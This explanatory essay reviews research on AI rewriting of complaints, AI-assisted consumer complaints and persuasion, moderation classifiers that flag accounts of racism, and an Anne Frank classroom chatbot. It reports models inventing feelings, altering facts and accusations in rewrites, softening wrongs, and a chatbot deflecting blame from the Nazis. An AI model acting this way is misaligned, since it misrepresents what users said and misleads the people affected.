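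Telling the models to preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone" made their changes 32% smaller overall. It restored the contractions and kept more of the story in the moment, but the rewrites still added hindsight and used fewer causal words than the originals. It could also lead models to invent feelings, as when Claude added "Something inside me shifted" to a writer's account of messaging a stranger whose username worried them. Llama had a related habit in the polishing study, where its messages grew by about a third when users asked it to keep their tone. In a complaint, invented feelings would be worse than missing ones, because the complainant would appear to say things they hadn't said.

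The models made nearly the same changes when the prompt said only "rewrite", so the tendency doesn't depend on a user asking for better prose. Van Nuenen says the study cannot separate the effects of the original training text from those of later training or default settings. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect RLHF is the cause. Their theory is that a model rewarded for pleasing many people learns to write whatever most people find convincing. They had no base model to test this on, and the theory is as consistent with more emotional writing as with less.

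Two studies of general writing style suggest that post-training makes models write less like people. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared how closely models matched the variety of human writing, and a base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) cites earlier work in which a Llama model wrote much more like humans before instruction training than after it. Neither study involved polishing or anger, and neither separated the effects of harmlessness training from those of other post-training. They make it more likely that post-training gives models a preferred style, which the models then apply to other people's drafts.

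### Formal, but not friendly

Workplace emails show what that preferred style looks like. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, had people play an HR officer at an invented company and write emails to handle awkward situations, such as refusing a new employee a private office. Gemini 3 Flash rated each email from 1 to 7 for formality and for empathy, meaning how far it acknowledged the recipient's point of view and tried to help. Emails written by models were mostly formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more. When models rewrote people's emails, they moved them towards that style, and changed the emails furthest from it the most.

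Empathy in this sense is directed at the recipient, so a more empathetic letter from the tenant would sympathise with the landlord, like the soft version's "I know how busy your team must be". The firm version is formal and makes no concessions. Few emails in the study were like that, whether people or models wrote them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may lack the skill to be both uncompromising and professional. The tasks also discouraged such emails, since an HR officer who has to refuse a request without putting the employee off has good reason to be warm.

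Most of the curt human emails didn't express moral anger. In one, a player told two quarrelling colleagues, "if you two don't work together, you're both fired". A model replaced the threat with a warmer opening about the deadline, which was probably an improvement.

Another rewrite is more worrying because the writer represented the stronger party. A player had told a new father that the company was "very rigid" and would make no allowance for his childcare. Claude 3.5 Haiku's version opened by congratulating him on his newborn son and said that balancing work and family can be hard. The original was cold, but it made the company's position clear to him. Polishing can hide a wrong from the person who suffers it, as well as soften that person's complaint.

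Writers have an incentive to accept these changes. With GPT-4o as the judge, people's emails solved 23.5% of the problems, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2, and model rewrites usually improved the human drafts. These scores are one model's ratings of emails to employees, so they don't show that a landlord would respond better to a polished complaint. Nguyen and colleagues say that a customer facing a bureaucratic company may need very strong wording to get through.

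They also tested whether a 30-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model could write bluntly on request, by asking it to rewrite emails to score 1 out of 7 on both empathy and formality. It failed until they showed it curt emails written by people, and then more of its rewrites were as blunt as requested.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. For Qwen, curt human emails had a perplexity of 38.96, compared with 16.18 for other human emails and 2.45 for the model's own attempts at curtness. Once Qwen had been given the examples, the perplexity of curt human emails fell to 10.80, below the 14.63 for other human emails. Qwen may partly have been copying the examples' wording, and the researchers had no base model for comparison, so they could not tell whether post-training had made curt emails so improbable. But Qwen could still write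 curtly after seeing examples, which suggests that a tenant might get a firmer letter by pasting in one she admires than by asking for "a firm tone".

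## Consumer complaints and political advocacy written with AI

A tenant who sends a softened letter may still get her repairs, perhaps sooner than if she had sent an angry one. The best evidence comes from complaints to American banks and lenders, where people who use AI win redress somewhat more often. AI-written political arguments also change minds at least as well as those written by ordinary people, although readers think their authors are less angry. Getting sympathisers to act seems to work differently, because the factual style that changed opinions most was the least effective at getting people to sign a petition.

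### Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator

Americans can complain about a bank, lender or credit-reporting company to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards the complaint to the company, which has to respond, and publishes the text if the writer agrees. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 17.7% of the text of these complaints by August 2024, using a method with a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. The share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%), so AI may be helping people who find formal letters hard to write. The study did not settle whether using AI got people better results.

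Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analyzed 1.13 million consumer complaints from 2015 to 2024. They counted a complaint as AI-assisted only if a commercial detector gave at least 99% confidence, which produced a lower share, 9.8% in March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies granted relief in 49.3% of the AI-assisted complaints and 39.9% of those that appeared to be written entirely by people. Relief usually doesn't involve a payment; in the historical figures used in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, for example, companies closed 31.8% of complaints with a non-monetary remedy, such as correcting a credit report, and 2.6% with a payment.

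People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so the researchers looked for something that affects AI use without affecting a company's decision. They chose two facts about the writer's zip code: the share of households with internet access, and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, and neither predicted relief before ChatGPT existed. The researchers then fitted this model:

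$$P(\text{relief}_i) = \beta_1\,\text{AI}_i + \beta_2\,\hat{r}_i + \text{controls}_i$$

- $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if complaint $i$ was AI-assisted and 0 otherwise.
- $\hat{r}_i$ measures how far the writer's actual use of AI differed from what the zip code and other known facts would predict.
- The controls include the month, the state, the type of problem and a numerical summary of what the complaint says.

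AI help raised the chance of relief by an estimated 6.9 percentage points ($\beta_1$ = 0.069, 95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9 points). The estimate of $\beta_2$ was slightly negative, at −0.005, and Shin and colleagues take this as a sign that AI attracts people whose complaints would otherwise have done worse.

The method is reasonable, but it would mislead if the same zip codes began to get better results after 2022 for some other reason. It also can't fully separate tone from content, because an assistant can also tell a consumer which law applies. A tenant who learned from a chatbot that her landlord had 24 hours to act would have a stronger complaint, whatever its tone. In an earlier version of the research, *Large language models can enhance persuasion through linguistic feature alignment* (2023), Shin and Kim noticed duplicate complaints that cited exact sections of the Fair Credit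 Reporting Act, perhaps written by legal agents.

### The same facts, better presented

Shin and colleagues addressed this problem with three experiments that held the facts constant. ChatGPT edited real complaints, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation if they were handling the complaint. No participant saw two versions of the same complaint.

| Raters | What ChatGPT improved | Rise in rating |
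|---|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.31 |
| 303 people with experience in finance | Clarity, coherence or professionalism | 0.32 |
| 406 people with experience in finance | Clarity, with the length kept about the same | 0.17 |

The smaller figure in the last row may mean that some of the benefit came from length, though that experiment also used different complaints. The researchers had earlier asked people to rate unedited complaints whose outcomes were known. Those that had won money scored 4.75 on average, and those that hadn't scored 4.20. A gain of 0.31 from editing is more than half of that 0.55-point difference.

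But Shin and colleagues did not measure anger. Edits for professionalism had the largest effect (0.38), and in Chen and Chen's polishing tests, asking for a more professional message removed the most hostility. If the edits did remove anger, the calmer tone might have helped, or it might have done some harm that the clearer writing outweighed. To find out, researchers would need to compare equally clear angry and calm versions of each complaint.

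In the earlier paper, Shin and Kim compared AI-assisted complaints with human ones on the same topics and from the same zip codes. The AI-assisted ones were more polite but very slightly more negative, according to a program built for financial text. Like Chen and Chen's tests, this comparison shows no sign of a shift towards optimism.

In the same study, 212 people read complaints and rated what they would want ChatGPT to change if they had written them. "More clear" scored 3.78 out of 5. "Less emotional" scored 2.82, tied for last, and "more polite" scored only slightly higher. Many people who ask for a clear or professional complaint may therefore get a calmer one than they wanted.

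The setting also favours calm writing. A company that receives a complaint through the bureau must answer it, so the writer doesn't need anger to get attention. Because the study covers complaints that someone has to read, it can't show whether a fourth polite report would fare any better with the tenant's landlord, who had already ignored three about mould.

### When an AI system decides the remedy

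Companies increasingly use language models to sort and resolve complaints, and *Same Facts, Different Remedy* tests how much a complaint's writing style affects the models' decisions. Two models, instructed to preserve every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles representing different combinations of age, region, education and social class. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. The study did not compare angry complaints with calm ones.

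Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-class styles got slightly more generous decisions, but every difference in the rate of monetary awards was below half a percentage point. Changing the facts had a far larger effect. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often when the researchers added a documented bank error and a financial loss to a complaint than when they recast the problem as the writer's own mistake or as something the writer had agreed to. So a rewrite of the tenant's complaint would probably do far more damage by removing the three dates on which she reported the mould than by removing "I am so angry I can hardly type".

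The experiment came closest to testing calmness when GPT-4o-mini rewrote 500 complaints, in all 36 styles, as plain, neutral and polite text. The rewrites scored 0.14 lower for emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.38 higher for formality. The systems responded to the facts about as strongly as before. In GPT-4o-mini's decisions, the advantage of educated writing shrank by 94% and that of higher-class writing by 87%. In another system, Jev, however, the advantages of older and educated writers became disadvantages. The test measured gaps between groups, so it suggests that calm rewriting can sometimes make treatment more equal, but it doesn't show that calm complaints do better.

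Chance also played a large part. Two styles of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, and most of that variation was unrelated to the social group the style suggested. Someone who softens a complaint and loses could easily blame the softening when a trivial change of wording would have produced the same result.

### Changing the minds of people who disagree

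In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Two of the three experiments also tested messages written by ordinary people. The AI messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with 3.4 for the human messages. For an assault weapons ban, the increases were 1.8 points with the AI messages and 2.4 with the human ones. Both differences were well within the margin of error.

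Nearly all the readers assumed that a person had written the message. When AI had written it, they rated its author about 7 points less angry and 9 points less given to storytelling than when a person had, and between 3 and 4 points more logical and better informed. They saw no clear difference in how assertive, moral or warm the author was. The AI messages were somewhat like the firm version of the tenant's letter, which is less furious than her draft but not timid.

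The wording is less reassuring because "they" made up 1.0% of the words in the AI messages, compared with 1.8% in the human ones. "We" was more common in the AI messages, and "I" almost never appeared. Overall emotional tone did not differ significantly. A message with plenty of feeling but fewer references to "them" sounds like Osler's indignation, in which someone condemns an offence without naming an offender. This may matter little for a smoking ban, which has no obvious culprit, but it would matter for a campaign against a negligent landlord.

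Bai and colleagues' statistical analysis suggests that seeming less angry made the AI messages slightly more persuasive, by about 0.3 points, though they warn that this kind of analysis can't establish causes. They also didn't compare the messages with a base model's, so the study can't show where the calmer tone came from.

Models have since become much better persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and several groups of people changed others' opinions in live text conversations. On British policy questions, the models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The models' advantage over the debaters, who had received coaching by then, disappeared when the researchers limited the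 models to a debater's message length and writing speed.

The models seem to have been persuasive because they could make many claims. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, while a restricted one made about 12. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. The models also used fewer intensifying words than people did, though they hedged less too. If the same holds for letters, the tenant's letter would lose little persuasive force if an assistant deleted "extremely".

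The study doesn't show that anger fails to persuade, because the models all had instructions to provide information and nobody compared an angry model with a calm one. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which is a more worrying result for anyone with a true grievance. The tenant and her landlord can both have an AI argue their case, and the landlord can probably afford to use it more.

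### Getting supporters to act

Anger may be more useful for motivating people who already agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to British adults about real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They counted a signature only if the person went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

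Models that changed opinions more did not reliably produce more signatures. In the first experiment, models that supplied information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for models with other persuasive instructions. Yet the two approaches raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points. Across all the versions tested, the effects on opinions and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other). With only 15 and 8 versions, these correlations could miss a moderate link. But opinions also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

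The second experiment compared eight strategies, and one of them used moral anger directly. It told the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage through vivid images and by presenting the issue as an injustice. These are some of the effects on signing:

| What the model did | Rise in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Helped the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
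| Led the person through growing commitments | 20.6 |
| Aroused empathy and moral outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Gave information about the issue | 16.2 |

Outrage and empathy together clearly worked, but practical planning did at least as well. A tenant who wants her neighbours to sign a petition about mould may gain more by telling them exactly where and when to sign than by making the text angrier. Because the instruction combined outrage with empathy, the experiment doesn't show how much anger contributed on its own.

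The models were finished assistants from four developers, and the results were broadly similar across them. Participants generally reported the reaction each strategy was meant to produce. Post-training, including any safety training, evidently hadn't removed these models' ability to stir moral feeling when instructed to in a system prompt. A campaigner who asks a chatbot for help without mentioning outrage might still get something much milder.

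Results for emotional appeals were different in fundraising. In the last experiment of the study with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per person over the control group, and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

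Claude's instructions were to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves rather than to arouse emotion. Donors and non-donors together still rated Claude higher than the canvassers for arousing emotion and for all six other qualities linked to giving. The researchers caution that people who feel convinced may give high ratings for everything. Even so, plain facts about a suffering child may move people without emotional wording. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

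Signing a petition or giving up a few pence takes little effort or money, and people may need more anger before they join a strike or confront a landlord. Neither study had a model write a protest speech. The petitions came from campaigning organisations, and the models only talked to one person at a time. A speech has to show a crowd that its members share a grievance, which a private chat can't do.

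### Putting a wrong on record

A complaint that persuades nobody can still serve as evidence later. The coroner's findings on Awaab Ishak's death depended on when his landlord had learned of the mould and what it did afterwards. To be useful as evidence, a complaint has to state accurately who did what and when. A higher rate of relief doesn't show that complaints meet that standard.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* comes closer to measuring this, because two AI auditors compared rewritten complaints with the originals. The model had instructions to preserve every fact, but at least one auditor found a factual change that could affect the remedy in 13.2% of the rewrites in different social styles and 6.5% of the plain, polite ones. The auditors often disagreed, and both flagged the same text in only 1.8% and 0.2% of cases, respectively. In the social-style rewrites, the changes mostly concerned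 amounts, events, certainty and responsibility. Changes to certainty and responsibility can alter the accusation itself. For example, replacing "you knew" with "you may have been aware" makes a letter calmer but misstates what the writer alleged.

The bureau's published complaints are also a record of how companies treat people. If a few models write much of that record, serious and minor wrongs may start to sound alike, as hostile and mild comments did after Llama polished them. Shin and colleagues propose building AI help into the bureau's complaint form, which would probably benefit people who struggle to write. The bureau could then send the company the clearer, edited version and keep the writer's angrier draft on file with it.

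## Moderation systems and posts about experiencing racism

A social media post about racism may disappear before many people see it, because a moderation classifier or another user can flag it for removal, whereas a complaint sent through the consumer bureau reaches the company, which has to answer it. Classifiers and users both flag posts about being a target of racism more often than posts about other bad experiences. Newer moderation systems still often mistake a group's own use of a slur for an attack on that group. But moderators also miss a lot of real abuse, so if a platform simply removed less, people targeted by racism would see more abuse.

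### Accounts of racism on a neighbourhood platform

Suppose a mother writes on a neighbourhood site that the man at number 12 called her son the n-word and told him to get off the pavement. Her post reports a wrong, identifies the person responsible and contains a slur.

Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, studied posts in which people on a neighbourhood platform described being targets of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the latest large language models at the time, flagged these posts as toxic disproportionately often. The tools may still have flagged only a minority of them, and a platform may keep a post that a tool has flagged.

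An earlier dissertation on the same question, *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), found that algorithms and people both censored posts about racial discrimination more than posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. This is a reason to doubt that the tools were reacting only to how unpleasant accounts of racism are to read. It is unclear how much of the difference came from anger or from quoted slurs, since either might be more common in accounts of racism. The comparison is good evidence that platforms censor grievances about racism, but weaker evidence that the tools penalise anger itself.

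Ordinary users also flagged the accounts of racism disproportionately. These users have had no safety training, so the pattern can arise without it, and replacing a platform's software with volunteers might not solve the problem. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor says it supports Black Lives Matter* reports that Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, lost access for 48 hours after she called out "racists on Nextdoor" for their comments about protests there. Volunteer moderators had flagged her post under a rule about keeping conversations "civil and respectful". Her post was mocking, which gave them grounds to apply the rule, but a civility rule covers only tone, so they could apply it without considering whether she was right about her neighbours.

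Removing a post affects people besides its writer. In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that Black Americans who merely witnessed this kind of suppression thought worse of the community and of their own place in it. Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) point out in *I'm so sick and tired of this* that talking about racism on social media has particular benefits for people who have experienced it, so the writer may lose those benefits when the post is removed.

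Lee and colleagues also found that reframing the platform guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to silence accounts of racism. This is encouraging, because rewriting guidelines takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to change their politics. But it won't guarantee the mother a sympathetic hearing. Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues (2024), in *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial*, found that people who watch others deny somebody's account of racism disapprove of the denial but also adopt it themselves.

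### How a classifier learns to flag testimony

Developers train a toxicity classifier on posts that people have rated. The classifier learns which features of a text predict a high rating, whether or not those features made the text offensive. For example, 100 training posts might contain the same slur. In 80 of them the writer attacks somebody, and in the other 20 the writer reports what an attacker said. A classifier that relied only on the word would give all 100 posts a score of about 0.8, including those that report abuse.

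A better classifier takes account of the surrounding words, but it still has to learn the difference between using a slur and mentioning one. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that language systems often missed this distinction and so censored counterspeech, which challenges hateful posts and often quotes them. Teaching the systems the distinction reduced the errors. However, abusers can exploit it by presenting an attack as a quotation or as a challenge to somebody else.

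Dialect, like a slur, can lead a classifier to mark an inoffensive post as offensive. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues at the University of Washington examined two collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensive language. According to the university's Allen School (2019), a classifier wrongly marked 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive in one collection, compared with 9% of those in general American English. In the other collection, the figures were 26% and 5%. The researchers inferred each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, so these figures compare tweets by dialect, not by the author's race.

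The bias began with the people who labelled the tweets, who marked phrases as offensive that were ordinary among the people using them (Fortune, 2019). The classifier learned to do the same. Perspective showed the same pattern. MIT Center for Civic Media's *Filtering Rudeness on Social Media* describes a filter built on Perspective that rated two posts "very rude", even though one used "queen" to celebrate women and the other encouraged a friend with "betta do it sis".

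Neither of those writers was angry, so the errors are another reason to distinguish toxicity from anger. But the errors still put angry writers at a disadvantage. If a classifier already gives a friendly post in African American English a high score, an angry post in the same dialect needs less anger to be flagged.

More varied raters would help with dialect, but those raters wouldn't necessarily want fewer posts removed. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, the odds that LGBTQ+ participants rated a comment as toxic were 1.64 times those of otherwise similar participants who were not LGBTQ+. The odds were lower among people who regularly saw others attacked online, perhaps because they had become used to it. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) used a simulation to show that when a group supplies fewer of the judgements, a platform protects its members less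 well from content they find toxic.

### From the filter to the model

Developers can also use toxicity classifiers to delete text from a language model's training data, or to steer a finished model away from words that would score as highly toxic. Either method can carry the classifier's mistakes into what the model writes.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues compared language models before and after several kinds of detoxification. Detoxification made the models worse at handling African American English and text mentioning minority groups, more so than English associated with white writers. The researchers traced the problem to the toxicity data, in which harmless features of minority writing were correlated with toxic labels.

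This evidence links safety measures to a loss of voice more directly than the moderation studies do, because it compares the same model before and after those measures. However, the loss was in dialect and subject matter, and nobody measured moral anger. The methods also differ from the preference training that shapes today's assistants. Even so, filtering posts like the mother's out of the training data would leave a model with fewer examples of people accusing somebody of racism, and the model might then write such accusations badly or in somebody else's style.

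### Newer systems and reclaimed slurs

Perspective is being phased out, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy to each post. In principle, this should work well in the mother's case, because the policy can allow posts that describe racism.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems, four of them built for moderation, with Perspective as a baseline. They used 300 posts containing the n-word, a slur for gay men (the "f-word") or the "b-word" for women. Members of the groups concerned had judged that about 59% of the posts reclaimed the word, that is, used it to express pride or friendship within the group.

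Overall agreement between the systems and the majority of these raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance. On the n-word nearly every system scored below zero, and the best reached 0.04. Simply calling every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. (The Omni result is puzzling, since the paper describes Omni-Moderation as a tool that gives scores but also reports written explanations from it.)

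WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 100% of the reclaimed uses and nearly all the derogatory ones, so it was probably reacting to the slur itself. This is weak evidence of how platforms behave, because WildGuard is mainly a tool for checking conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, is a better test of whether a system follows its own policy. Its hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people". Friendly use of a slur within a group does neither, but Llama Guard 3 often flagged it as hate, particularly when the slur was the n-word or the f-word.

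The raters often disagreed with one another, which makes the low agreement scores harder to interpret. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the judgements for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* from 21 people recruited through groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. The raters' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 again means chance, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The systems also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Chance and Chang see the n-word results as a burden on Black users, and they may be right, but a majority vote among a few people who barely agree is an unreliable standard for judging any system.

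Some of the disagreement arises because the text of a post often doesn't show who wrote it, and the same sentence can be affectionate from one writer and hateful from another. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores matched the raters' judgments better when the raters assumed that the author was an outsider. A classifier given only the text therefore tends to score posts by a group's own members as if outsiders had written them.

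The audit has a more serious gap for studying testimony, because Chance and Chang used only two labels and counted every post that didn't reclaim a slur as derogatory. The mother isn't reclaiming the n-word when she reports what her neighbour called her son, so a system that flagged her post would probably be scored as correct. The raters had separately noted whether a post quoted a slur, recalled an incident or answered hate speech, so researchers could use the same 300 posts to examine those cases directly.

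Changing the written policy helped some systems. Google's ShieldGemma estimates how likely a post is to violate a policy the user supplies. When the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, the estimate fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for identifying reclaimed uses, which combines the share it found with the share of its identifications that were correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

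Chance and Chang call this a uniform drop that didn't help the model tell the two uses apart. That seems a little harsh, since the estimates for reclaimed uses fell about twice as far. But much of the gain probably did come from lowering all the estimates, which also lets more real abuse through. Among other systems, definitions moved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 towards the raters' judgements but moved Llama 3 away from them. A platform therefore can't assume that a new guideline will affect a language model the way one affected Lee and colleagues' participants.

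The gap may have narrowed, since Perspective did worse than most of the newer systems in Chance and Chang's audit. *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, a small retest of counterspeech, also reports some improvement. It used 10 posts that Perspective had wrongly flagged and 10 politely worded hateful posts that Perspective had missed. A prompt built on a definition of hate speech that includes systemic discrimination got about 70–80% of the 20 right. But Perspective had failed on all 20, so almost any other tool would look better on them.

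None of this shows how current systems treat people who describe their own experience of racism. The models in the 2026 audit, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well behind today's. To test this directly, researchers could run the neighbourhood posts that Lee and colleagues studied, along with the race-neutral complaints, through the moderation systems that platforms use now.

These errors also occur on subjects other than race. Chance and colleagues cite earlier research in which moderation systems over-policed posts about identity more generally. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) cite leaked Meta documents about mistakes by the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content. Such mistakes matter for political protest because angry writers may name armed groups or describe violence in order to condemn it.

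### The abuse that moderators miss

People whose testimony platforms remove often also need protection from abuse. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* cites research linking online racism with depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts among young Black and Asian American adults. Part of that link may exist because people who already have suicidal thoughts spend more time online, but moderators still have good reason to take the harm seriously.

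Removing abusive communities and accounts can also reduce abuse. *X under Musk's leadership* summarises earlier studies in which hate speech on Reddit fell after the site banned hateful communities, and followers of prominent offensive users on X posted less toxic content after X removed those users' accounts.

Much abuse stays online even after users report it. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* gives removal rates of about 19% for antisemitic content that users had formally flagged and 18% for content they hadn't, so flagging made almost no difference.

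Meta's recent history shows what can happen when a platform tries to make fewer wrongful removals. In January 2025 it cut back moderation, saying it had been censoring too much harmless content. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, describes a test by the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism. The group watched antisemitic videos on a new account and found that in less than an hour nearly everything in its Instagram feed was antisemitic. An ordinary user's feed would look different because the testers had sought out such videos, and the result reflects Instagram's recommendation system as well as its moderation.

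The cutback didn't end complaints of wrongful removal either. In the same month as the Nexus report, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cited an advocacy group's count of more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts that Meta had suspended in a week, even though they had apparently not broken its rules. That is a tiny number for a platform of that size, and the count comes from campaigners. But the two reports together suggest that a platform can be lax about abuse and still wrongly silence users.

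Some cases are hard even for a careful human moderator. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) describes a Facebook post by Carolyn Wysinger. The actor Liam Neeson had gone on television to deny being racist, on what would have been the 24th birthday of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager shot dead in 2012. "White men are so fragile," Wysinger wrote in response, adding that a Black person's mere presence challenged everything in them. Facebook took the post down. One Techdirt reader called her sentence borderline racist.

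Wysinger's anger came from a real grievance, but the sentence blamed white men in general, most of whom had nothing to do with it. Even an unbiased classifier would catch it if the rules forbade generalising about a race. Better training data wouldn't settle whether such a rule should treat remarks about white men and Black people the same way, because that is a political choice. The mother's post is easier to judge, because she accuses one man of something he did.

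### How one threshold trades the two errors

A classifier gives a score, and the platform chooses the threshold above which it removes a post. Take an invented platform with 1,000 heated posts about race, of which 900 are testimony and 100 are abuse. The classifier scores them like this:

| Score | Testimony | Abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 600 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 180 | 20 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 90 | 40 |
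| 0.9 and above | 30 | 30 |

The platform can now choose among three thresholds:

| Remove posts that score at least | Testimony wrongly removed | Abuse missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 70 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents the wrongful removal of 90 pieces of testimony but leaves up 40 more abusive posts. The change is worthwhile if leaving up one abusive post does less harm than wrongly removing 2.25 (90/40) pieces of testimony. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would wrongly remove nine more pieces of testimony for each extra abusive post caught. Nobody can calculate how much worse it is to leave up a threat than to remove a piece of testimony, and platforms might reasonably set different thresholds for threats and for insults.

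At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier removes 70% of the abuse and only about 13% of the testimony. But testimony is so much more common in this set that it makes up 120 of the 190 posts removed. Even among posts scoring above 0.9, half are testimony. Real scores can be about as unreliable. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half the participants agreed when Perspective rated something 90% likely to be toxic.

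A single threshold also treats people unequally if the scores are biased. Suppose the classifier adds 0.2 to the score of every post in African American English. A threshold of 0.7 then has the same effect on those writers as a threshold of 0.5 has on everyone else, and the platform removes a third of their posts about experiencing racism instead of 13%. Raising the threshold for everyone would keep some of those posts up but let more abuse through, while correcting the bias would keep them up without letting more abuse through.

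Platforms can combine automated scoring with human review. This one could automatically remove only posts scoring above 0.9 and send the 330 scoring between 0.5 and 0.9 to human reviewers. People also flag accounts of racism too readily, so the reviewers would need guidelines like those Lee and colleagues tested.

If a platform leaves all moderation to the classifier, writers may ask an assistant to soften their posts before they publish them. Softening the mother's post could remove the man at number 12 along with the slur. The assistant's edit would then flatten the post, but she would have asked for the edit because of the filter.

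The whole post also gets a single score. If the mother adds that her brothers will be waiting for the man tonight, the platform should act on the threat, but it could ask her to delete that sentence instead of removing the whole post.

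## Chatbots that speak as wronged people

A dead person can't correct a chatbot that speaks in their name, whereas the mother who posts about her neighbour can rewrite the post in her own words. In January 2025, a classroom chatbot playing Anne Frank discouraged a historian from "focusing on blame" for her death. The company's instructions explain part of that reply, but the chatbot kept its hopeful tone after the company changed them. Studies of simulated people suggest that models given little information about a person are often too upbeat, while models given samples of a real person's posts can be more hostile than that person.

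### Anne Frank on blame

Anne Frank was a Jewish girl who kept a diary while hiding from the Nazis and died of typhus at 15 in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp. SchoolAI, a Utah startup, offered teachers a chatbot that answered in her voice. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried the chatbot and found it avoided holding the Nazis responsible. "Instead of focusing on blame, let's remember the importance of learning from the past," it replied, before asking how history could help build "a more tolerant and peaceful world".

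This is one of the clearest cases of a real wrong with a known culprit. The soft version of the tenant's letter leaves out what the landlord did, but this reply goes further and treats the wish to name a culprit as a mistake.

The company responded within days. SchoolAI's *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025) explains that the chatbot had strict instructions to keep its answers short, stay "in character" and focus on a theme set for the lesson. It gives the question "Who killed you?" as an example and shows how the answer changed after the company added new instructions:

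| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Her death | "I died of illness in a concentration camp." | She died in Bergen-Belsen in early 1945, after her family "were discovered and deported". |
| Who was responsible | Nobody | A bracketed note names the Nazi regime. |
| The ending | "Let's focus on building a better future" | "I believed in the goodness of people", and a hope for "understanding and peace" |

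Brevity is a weak explanation for why the chatbot left out the Nazis. "The Nazis" would have been a shorter answer than the one it gave, which also included a sentence about a better future. Staying in character isn't a much better explanation. The real Anne Frank knew who was persecuting her family, and the character was already describing her own death, which the diary could not have covered.

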